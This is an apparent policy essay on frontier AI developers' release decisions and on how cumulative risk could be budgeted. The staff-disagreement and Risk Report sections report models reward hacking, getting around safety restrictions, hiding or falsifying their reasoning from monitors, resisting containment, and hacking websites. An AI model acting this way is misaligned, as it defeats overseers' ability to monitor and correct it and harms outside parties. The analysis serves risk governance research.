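Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve alone. On the first point, its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take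 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a developer deciding about a new model has good evidence only about an older one.

GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government action. Anthropic would attract less attention by publishing a report in which it admits the risk is too high but defends deploying the model. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return.

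Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and an earlier clause already let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They thought it was better for the company to be honest about this than to keep a promise it would not follow in practice. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Williams and Freund welcomed the new Risk Reports but noted that Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework".

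The change makes it harder to say whether Anthropic has exceeded its own tolerance, because a company cannot break a commitment it has withdrawn. Outsiders could still apply the old threshold to new models and record when a model crosses it. This would show how far the standard has moved, but not whether the old one was right.

### Frameworks without a total

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticised the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the essay in a series that represents its authors' views, not the institute's.

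Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer must avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They found that most frameworks attempted the first task, did worse at the second, and largely left out the third. For example, Anthropic's policy at that time did not cover highly persuasive models because Anthropic did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argued that Anthropic could leave out the danger if there was evidence that it was small, but not because it was poorly understood.

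Collman and colleagues mainly objected that the five frameworks listed separate dangers without estimating the total risk. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or explained how to estimate probabilities. The frameworks also treated test results as a reliable measure of what a model could do, although a test can show only that a model has at least a certain ability. Collman and colleagues wanted developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers they had not thought of, and to stop if it exceeded the expected benefits.

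One objection is that any such number would be a guess. Collman and colleagues answer that a developer should publish its guess so that others can criticise it, and update it as it learns more. The shuttle programme supports both sides. NASA's managers estimated the risk at 1 in 100,000, and doing so did not make them careful. But because they had stated a number, Feynman could point out that it implied launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and losing only one, whereas a claim that the risk was "very low" would have been harder to refute.

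The essay gives better evidence that companies had not measured the risk than that the risk was too high. Collman and colleagues expect that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, and suspect that companies avoid making one for that reason, but they give no estimate. Their criticism is also partly out of date, because OpenAI has since replaced the first version of its framework, which they reviewed, and Anthropic's Risk Reports now include an overall assessment of risk.

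### Pauses and withheld models

Events in 2026 suggest that developers do not release whatever they build. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also paused some training and, according to Inc. Russia, introduced a system called Control Room, which lets staff watch the computing tasks that models run inside the company and stop any that appear dangerous. Anthropic has said that it delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to do more security work.

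A company can lose customers by delaying a release, so these decisions are better evidence of caution than a policy promise. They also show that a series of separate judgements does not always end in approval.

But the companies explained each decision by citing a particular incident or a particular model's abilities, behaviour or security. They did not say that earlier releases had used up the risk they were willing to accept. A company could pause after every alarming event without ever considering the cumulative risk of the releases that caused no alarm.

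### Staff disagreement in November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

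The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, for two main reasons. First, more capable models are better at earning rewards in training by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

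Employees with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". (A post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the following day answered a different charge. According to Business Standard, rivals had accused Anthropic of being too willing to let AI systems make decisions that belong to people.)

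Mills's report is good evidence that staff disagree about the risk, but weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because its sources are anonymous and nobody outside the companies can examine the models. It also does not establish that earlier releases were too risky, because it concerns unreleased models.

The disagreement resembles the one between NASA's engineers and managers, except that NASA's engineers had put a number on the risk. If Anthropic and OpenAI asked their staff to estimate the risk anonymously before each release, they could see how much staff and executives disagree and whether the gap is growing. They could also compare the estimates with later events.

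Anthropic's reply points to another problem with counting risk by releases. Some employees have discussed keeping the most powerful models for internal use only. A developer that did this would have fewer releases to count, but its staff would still be using the models, which could still break out or sabotage the company's work. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened before any release decision.

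### Four explanations for continued release

At least four reasons could explain why developers continue to release models. They may overlook the cumulative risk because they judge each model separately. They may see the total risk but feel that competition leaves them no choice. They may believe that they learn enough from each release to make the next one safer. Or they may believe, correctly, that the risk is low.

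The developers' own statements support competition more than any other explanation. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping its commitment, and OpenAI's framework allows weaker safeguards in response to a competitor. These statements are not conclusive, because a company may prefer blaming its rivals to admitting that it wants the revenue. Commercial priorities can affect decisions even without a race. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build products with AI agents. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption or clients' needs, and paid less attention to effects on society such as job losses. They hesitated over safeguards that would reduce the product's value or delay it. They could have made the same choices while keeping track of cumulative risk. But they were building products,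 not deciding whether to release the most advanced models, so executives at Anthropic or OpenAI may think differently.

There is also some evidence that developers learn from releases. OpenAI, for example, quickly corrected GPT-4o. However, lessons about common faults may not reduce the chance of a rare catastrophe. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far does not establish that the risk is low, because it is also consistent with a risk of 1 per cent per release.

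These explanations predict different things, and researchers or regulators could look for them.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Separate judgement | Reviewers approve each release but reject the same releases when they see the combined risk |
| Competition | Reviewers still approve after seeing the combined risk, but would wait if their rivals also had to |
| Learning from use | Serious warning signs become rarer with each release, after allowing for greater use and better detection |
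| A correct belief that risk is low | Outsiders with full access reach similar estimates, and the developer's earlier forecasts of warning signs prove accurate |

More than one explanation may be true. Competition could encourage developers to judge each release separately, since executives who feel unable to stop releasing models have little reason to ask for an estimate of the total risk, which might show that they should.

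An experiment could separate the first two explanations. Researchers would give members of a developer's safety committee evidence on an imaginary model and ask whether to release it. Half would read the risk of that release, and half would read the combined risk of the next ten. Some in each half would also learn that all competitors had agreed to wait if the committee did. If separate judgement matters most, more members should refuse when they read the combined risk. If competition matters most, the competitors' agreement should have the larger effect. If neither makes a difference, the members may believe that the risk is low or that the benefits justify it, which the researchers could check by asking for their estimates.

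Few people sit on such committees, so the researchers would need to include staff from several companies or ask each person about several hypothetical models. Members might also be more cautious in a study than when deciding on a real launch. A developer could reduce this problem by asking its reviewers for both judgements before a real release and recording the answers.

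## Ways to judge releases together

To judge its releases together, a developer has to decide what to add up and over what period. It also has to name who will judge whether the total is too high and say what will happen if it is. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its deployed models at once but set no limit on the total. Several researchers have proposed limits, and regulators of nuclear plants and rocket launches already use them for approvals they give one at a time.

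### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's rewritten policy. It assesses Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use.

Each report must cover the models that are publicly available on a date Anthropic chooses, no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment (acting against its developer's intentions) or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. Staff assess the remaining risk from each threat and then the overall risk. They also review safeguards that lapsed or changed since the last report, and safety goals the company missed.

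Anthropic publishes its reports three to six months apart, and at its recent pace it would make two to four releases in a six-month gap. A public release between reports needs its own analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

In 2026, Anthropic changed which earlier models it compares a new public model with. Under the April version of the policy, it used those in the latest Risk Report. It now uses every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Suppose "significantly" more capable means 10 points higher on some scale of ability, the last Risk Report covered a model at 100 points, and Anthropic then releases models at 106 and 112. Under the April rule, the second release is 12 points above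 the model in the report and needs its own analysis. Under the current rule, it is only 6 points above the first release, so it needs none if Anthropic analysed that release in its system card. The change saves staff from repeating an analysis for two similar models, but it also lets the baseline rise between reports.

### The February ratings and METR's review

In February, Anthropic rated four threats. It called both the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk that they would help individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it do other things that might benefit society.

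METR reviewed the section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

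METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6. This included METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes into account corrections that Anthropic planned to make, METR no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence but still thought the evidence was too weak.

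Some of the reassuring evidence came only after release, as it did in METR's review of the sabotage report. A developer that added up the risks of its releases in advance would not have that evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk at least five times since October 2025. In a pilot report on the models in use in summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost the same. In April, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview separately and found the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they were doing. Anthropic (2026) first rated the risk "low" in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, then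 corrected this in June to "very low" to match the body.

The August Risk Report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's main argument still led to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had grown but kept the rating at "very low". Readers who followed only the ratings would have missed that increase, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had calculated a larger risk in August.

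Anthropic had good reason to be less certain. When it reviewed its past evaluations, it found 141,006 cases in which a model had unintended internet access, and three incidents in which models hacked real websites. It had not noticed these at the time, and began the review only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. thezvi points out that this makes it harder to accept Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model.

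The August report also revealed a model that Anthropic calls Model 2, which it uses internally and does not plan to release. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. It may be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, though both explanations are thezvi's guesses. Adding up the risk of Anthropic's releases would leave out Model 2, whereas the Risk Report includes it.

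Reviewing a whole period can also correct an earlier judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in Anthropic's filters lasted eleven months, and that the August report downgraded a February verdict. Reviewers of the next model would have had no particular reason to reopen that verdict.

### Whether the reports add up the risk

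Anthropic announced in February that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In August it came closer to doing so, at least in form. It defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It then divided the part it studied most closely into three kinds of misalignment: known kinds, unknown kinds that appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

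expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the sum of the three is the total. But Anthropic describes the quantities with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which nobody can multiply or add. thezvi accepts that the sum is true by definition but does not know how anyone would calculate it.

Readers could estimate the combined risk if the ratings had numbers attached. If "very low" meant a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in six months and "low" meant 1 per cent, February's four ratings would imply a combined risk of about 1.3 per cent for six months, or 2.6 per cent for a year. Raising one rating from "very low" to "low" would increase the six-month figure to about 2.2 per cent. Anthropic has not given its ratings any numerical values, so the real total could be far higher or lower.

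The reports thus describe the combined risk from many models at one date, but do not add up the risk over time. Each new rating replaces the last, and the policy does not require a running total. It also sets no risk level at which Anthropic must stop. When the misalignment rating rose in August, Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### Proposals for an explicit limit

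In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider how developers could use numerical risk thresholds, such as a 1 per cent chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A developer could estimate a model's risk and compare it with the threshold. It could also use the threshold to decide which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and make those its capability thresholds.

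Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer the second method for now because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They would rely more on direct comparison if the estimates improved. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. But a developer that works backwards from a yearly limit has to assume how many models it will have in use that year. If it later doubles that number, each capability threshold may be too lenient, even though no single model has become more dangerous.

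*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers state their risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time. The developer then converts that tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. One condition might be a score on a test of hacking ability, and the other how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that score. If the safeguards fall short, the developer has to stop until they are good enough.

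The period over which a developer judges risk affects how good its safeguards need to be. Suppose one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, which just meets the developer's yearly tolerance. If the developer releases four more models that each receive as many dangerous requests, five times as many will get through. To stay within its tolerance, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate of all five models to one in 50,000.

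Clymer and colleagues propose making a safety case for a stated deployment window, so that a single approval covers both the risk limit and the period it applies to. The developer divides the AI systems it wants to use into parts, estimates the chance that each part causes an outcome the developer must prevent, and then considers how the parts could fail together, for example if many copies of a model cooperated. Reviewers compare the result with the limit for the window and can withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the argument.

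Approval expires at the end of the window, so the developer regularly has to prove its case again. Anthropic's models, by contrast, stay in use after a Risk Report unless the company decides otherwise. The method works only if a single window covers all of the developer's models. If five models had separate, overlapping windows, each with a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent.

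### A yearly risk budget

A developer could also treat a yearly limit as a budget and charge each model against it. Suppose that it will accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in a calendar year. It begins the year with three models in use, and each adds 0.01 per cent to the risk for every month it stays in use. A new model adds the same amount per month, plus 0.05 per cent on release. The developer also reserves 0.14 per cent for dangers it has not thought of. When the percentages are this small, it can simply add them. With four planned releases, the year looks like this:

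| Charge | Months in use | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three existing models | 12 each | 0.36% |
| Reserve for unknown dangers | | 0.14% |
| Release on 1 February | 11 | 0.16% |
| Release on 1 May | 8 | 0.13% |
| Release on 1 August | 5 | 0.10% |
| Release on 1 November | 2 | 0.07% |
| Total | | 0.96% |

A fifth model released on 1 December would need 0.06 per cent, but the developer has only 0.04 per cent left. It could wait until January, improve the new model's safeguards, or withdraw one of its three oldest models on 1 November, which would save 0.02 per cent and bring the total to exactly 1 per cent. A limit on each release would give the developer no reason to consider the old model.

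The following year would be harder. The developer would begin with seven models in use, which would cost 0.84 per cent over twelve months. With the same reserve, it would have 0.02 per cent left, too little for even one release. It would have to withdraw more models or make them safer. (As before, this assumes that each model keeps its own users.)

New evidence can use up a budget even when the developer releases nothing. Suppose the developer learns at the end of July that each model in use adds 0.03 per cent a month instead of 0.01 per cent. The five models then in use would add another 0.5 per cent by the end of the year. Adding the charges already recorded for them and the reserve brings the total to 1.29 per cent, so the developer would have to restrict or withdraw models to stay within the limit. If the higher rate had applied since January, the developer would also have undercounted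 the risk in the first seven months by 0.6 per cent.

The risk from those months still counts against the budget even if nothing went wrong in them. The budget limits how much risk the developer takes, and good luck doesn't reduce the risk it took. If the developer can be sure that nothing went wrong, the danger from those months has passed. But if it stopped counting months once they turned out to be safe, it would always have a full budget for its next release, and would be back to judging releases one at a time.

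### Nuclear plants, rocket launches and British workplaces

American nuclear regulators have to decide whether to approve many small changes to the same plant, such as testing a pump less often. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, from 1998, considers both how much a change adds to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core and how high that chance is in total.

| Added chance of core damage per year | What the regulator normally does |
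|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, even if nobody has calculated the total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider the change |

A hundred changes that each added slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000 would together add almost 1 in 10,000, the guide's figure for the whole plant. The guide therefore says that decisions should account for the cumulative effect of changes. A plant's operator may also combine several changes in one request so that improvements offset increases, but should not use many small improvements to justify a large new danger.

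An AI developer could copy this arrangement by approving minor updates quickly, keeping a record of what they add, and requiring a full review once the total passed a certain level. This would deal with the objection that a joint judgement takes too long to make before every release.

American rocket ranges limit the risk to the public from each launch and from all launches in a year. Under the Range Commanders Council's standard 321, a launch may cause an average of at most 0.0001 public casualties, or one in 10,000 launches, and the limit for a year is 0.003. A range whose launches all carried the maximum risk would reach the yearly limit after 30 launches. To launch 60 rockets, it would have to halve their average risk. The Federal Aviation Administration also uses the figure of 0.0001 when it licenses commercial launches, but applies it to each launch separately, so under that rule alone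 the yearly risk to the public can grow with the number of launches.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive warns against "salami slicing", dividing a hazard into parts so small that each looks acceptable. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) uses much the same limits as the British nuclear industry and treats a yearly risk of death below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Suppose a factory has 20 pipes, and each has a 1 in 2,000,000 chance per year of killing a particular neighbour. The risk from each pipe is broadly acceptable by itself, but the factory as a whole imposes a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which its owner has to look for ways to reduce.

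Slicing also makes safety measures look too expensive. British employers may reject a measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An alarm that detects leaks from all 20 pipes might be too expensive to justify for any one pipe but easy to justify for the whole factory. Similarly, a system that monitors every model a developer runs could look wasteful in a review of one release.

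These industries have better evidence about risk than AI developers. Nuclear engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results, and range safety staff can calculate where debris from a rocket would fall. Most of their accidents also do only local harm. The precedents show that regulators can limit total risk while approving activities one at a time, but they don't show that anyone could calculate that total for AI.

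### Objections to a budget

Many people would say the probabilities are too uncertain to budget. If a developer underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, a budget of 1 per cent permits a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Such errors do not cancel out across releases, because a developer that misunderstands its models will probably make the same mistake about all of them. A precise-looking total could also give executives more confidence than the evidence justifies.

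A developer could respond by using the highest plausible estimate for each model instead of its best guess. If that estimate showed that a single release could use the whole budget, the developer would have learned something important about that release. It could also budget for events it can count. For example, it might allow ten serious cases a year, across all its models, of a model exceeding its permissions, and restrict access when it reaches the tenth. This limit would be a poor measure of catastrophic risk, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to it.

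Developers would also have an incentive to understate the risk. A team that needs 0.06 per cent but has only 0.04 per cent left will be tempted to find reasons why its model is a little safer than it first thought. Outside assessors could reduce this problem by making their estimates before they learn how much of the budget remains. METR's review shows that outsiders can find errors in a developer's argument. However, thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an external review of a Risk Report, did not do so in August.

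A strict limit might make reports less candid. Anthropic revealed the gap in its bioweapon filters and the unintended internet access in a report that could not by itself force the company to withdraw a model. thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, changed his mind partly because Anthropic disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. If each disclosure counted toward the limit, Anthropic might investigate less or describe its findings more favourably. A regulator could count problems that others discover more heavily than those a developer reports itself, but this would help only if others had a reasonable chance of discovering them.

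Even an honest budget covers only one developer, and the risks allowed under separate budgets add up, as in Krueger's example of ten companies. Nuclear regulation has the same weakness, since 100 reactors that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year would together have about a 1 per cent chance. But core damage does not usually become a public disaster, while some of the AI catastrophes developers worry about would affect everyone.

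In its February report, Anthropic partly addressed this by also considering how much risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like its own. This is a useful test of whether a company's behaviour would be acceptable as a general rule. It does not measure the actual total, because other developers may be more careless. To limit that total, a government, or companies acting by agreement, would have to set one risk budget and divide it among developers. Companies would argue over their shares, and whoever set the budget would have to reserve some of it for new developers or keep them out.

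Finally, a budget could block a release that makes people safer. Suppose an old model adds 0.03 per cent risk a month, and its replacement would add 0.05 per cent on release and 0.01 per cent a month afterwards. If the developer withdraws the old model at once, the replacement makes up for its initial risk in two and a half months. A budget that counted only the risk of new releases could keep the more dangerous model in use. The developer should therefore be able to deduct the risk of the model it withdraws, much as a nuclear operator can combine an improvement with another change.

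Models that reduce risks from elsewhere are harder to account for. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders, which may have helped them repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited with other companies' models. A budget that gave no credit for this would discourage a valuable kind of release. But any developer can claim that its model will help defenders, and prevented attacks are hard to measure. A safer rule would give credit only for models that a developer has withdrawn, and let a regulator approve defensive releases as exceptions while still counting their risk in the total.
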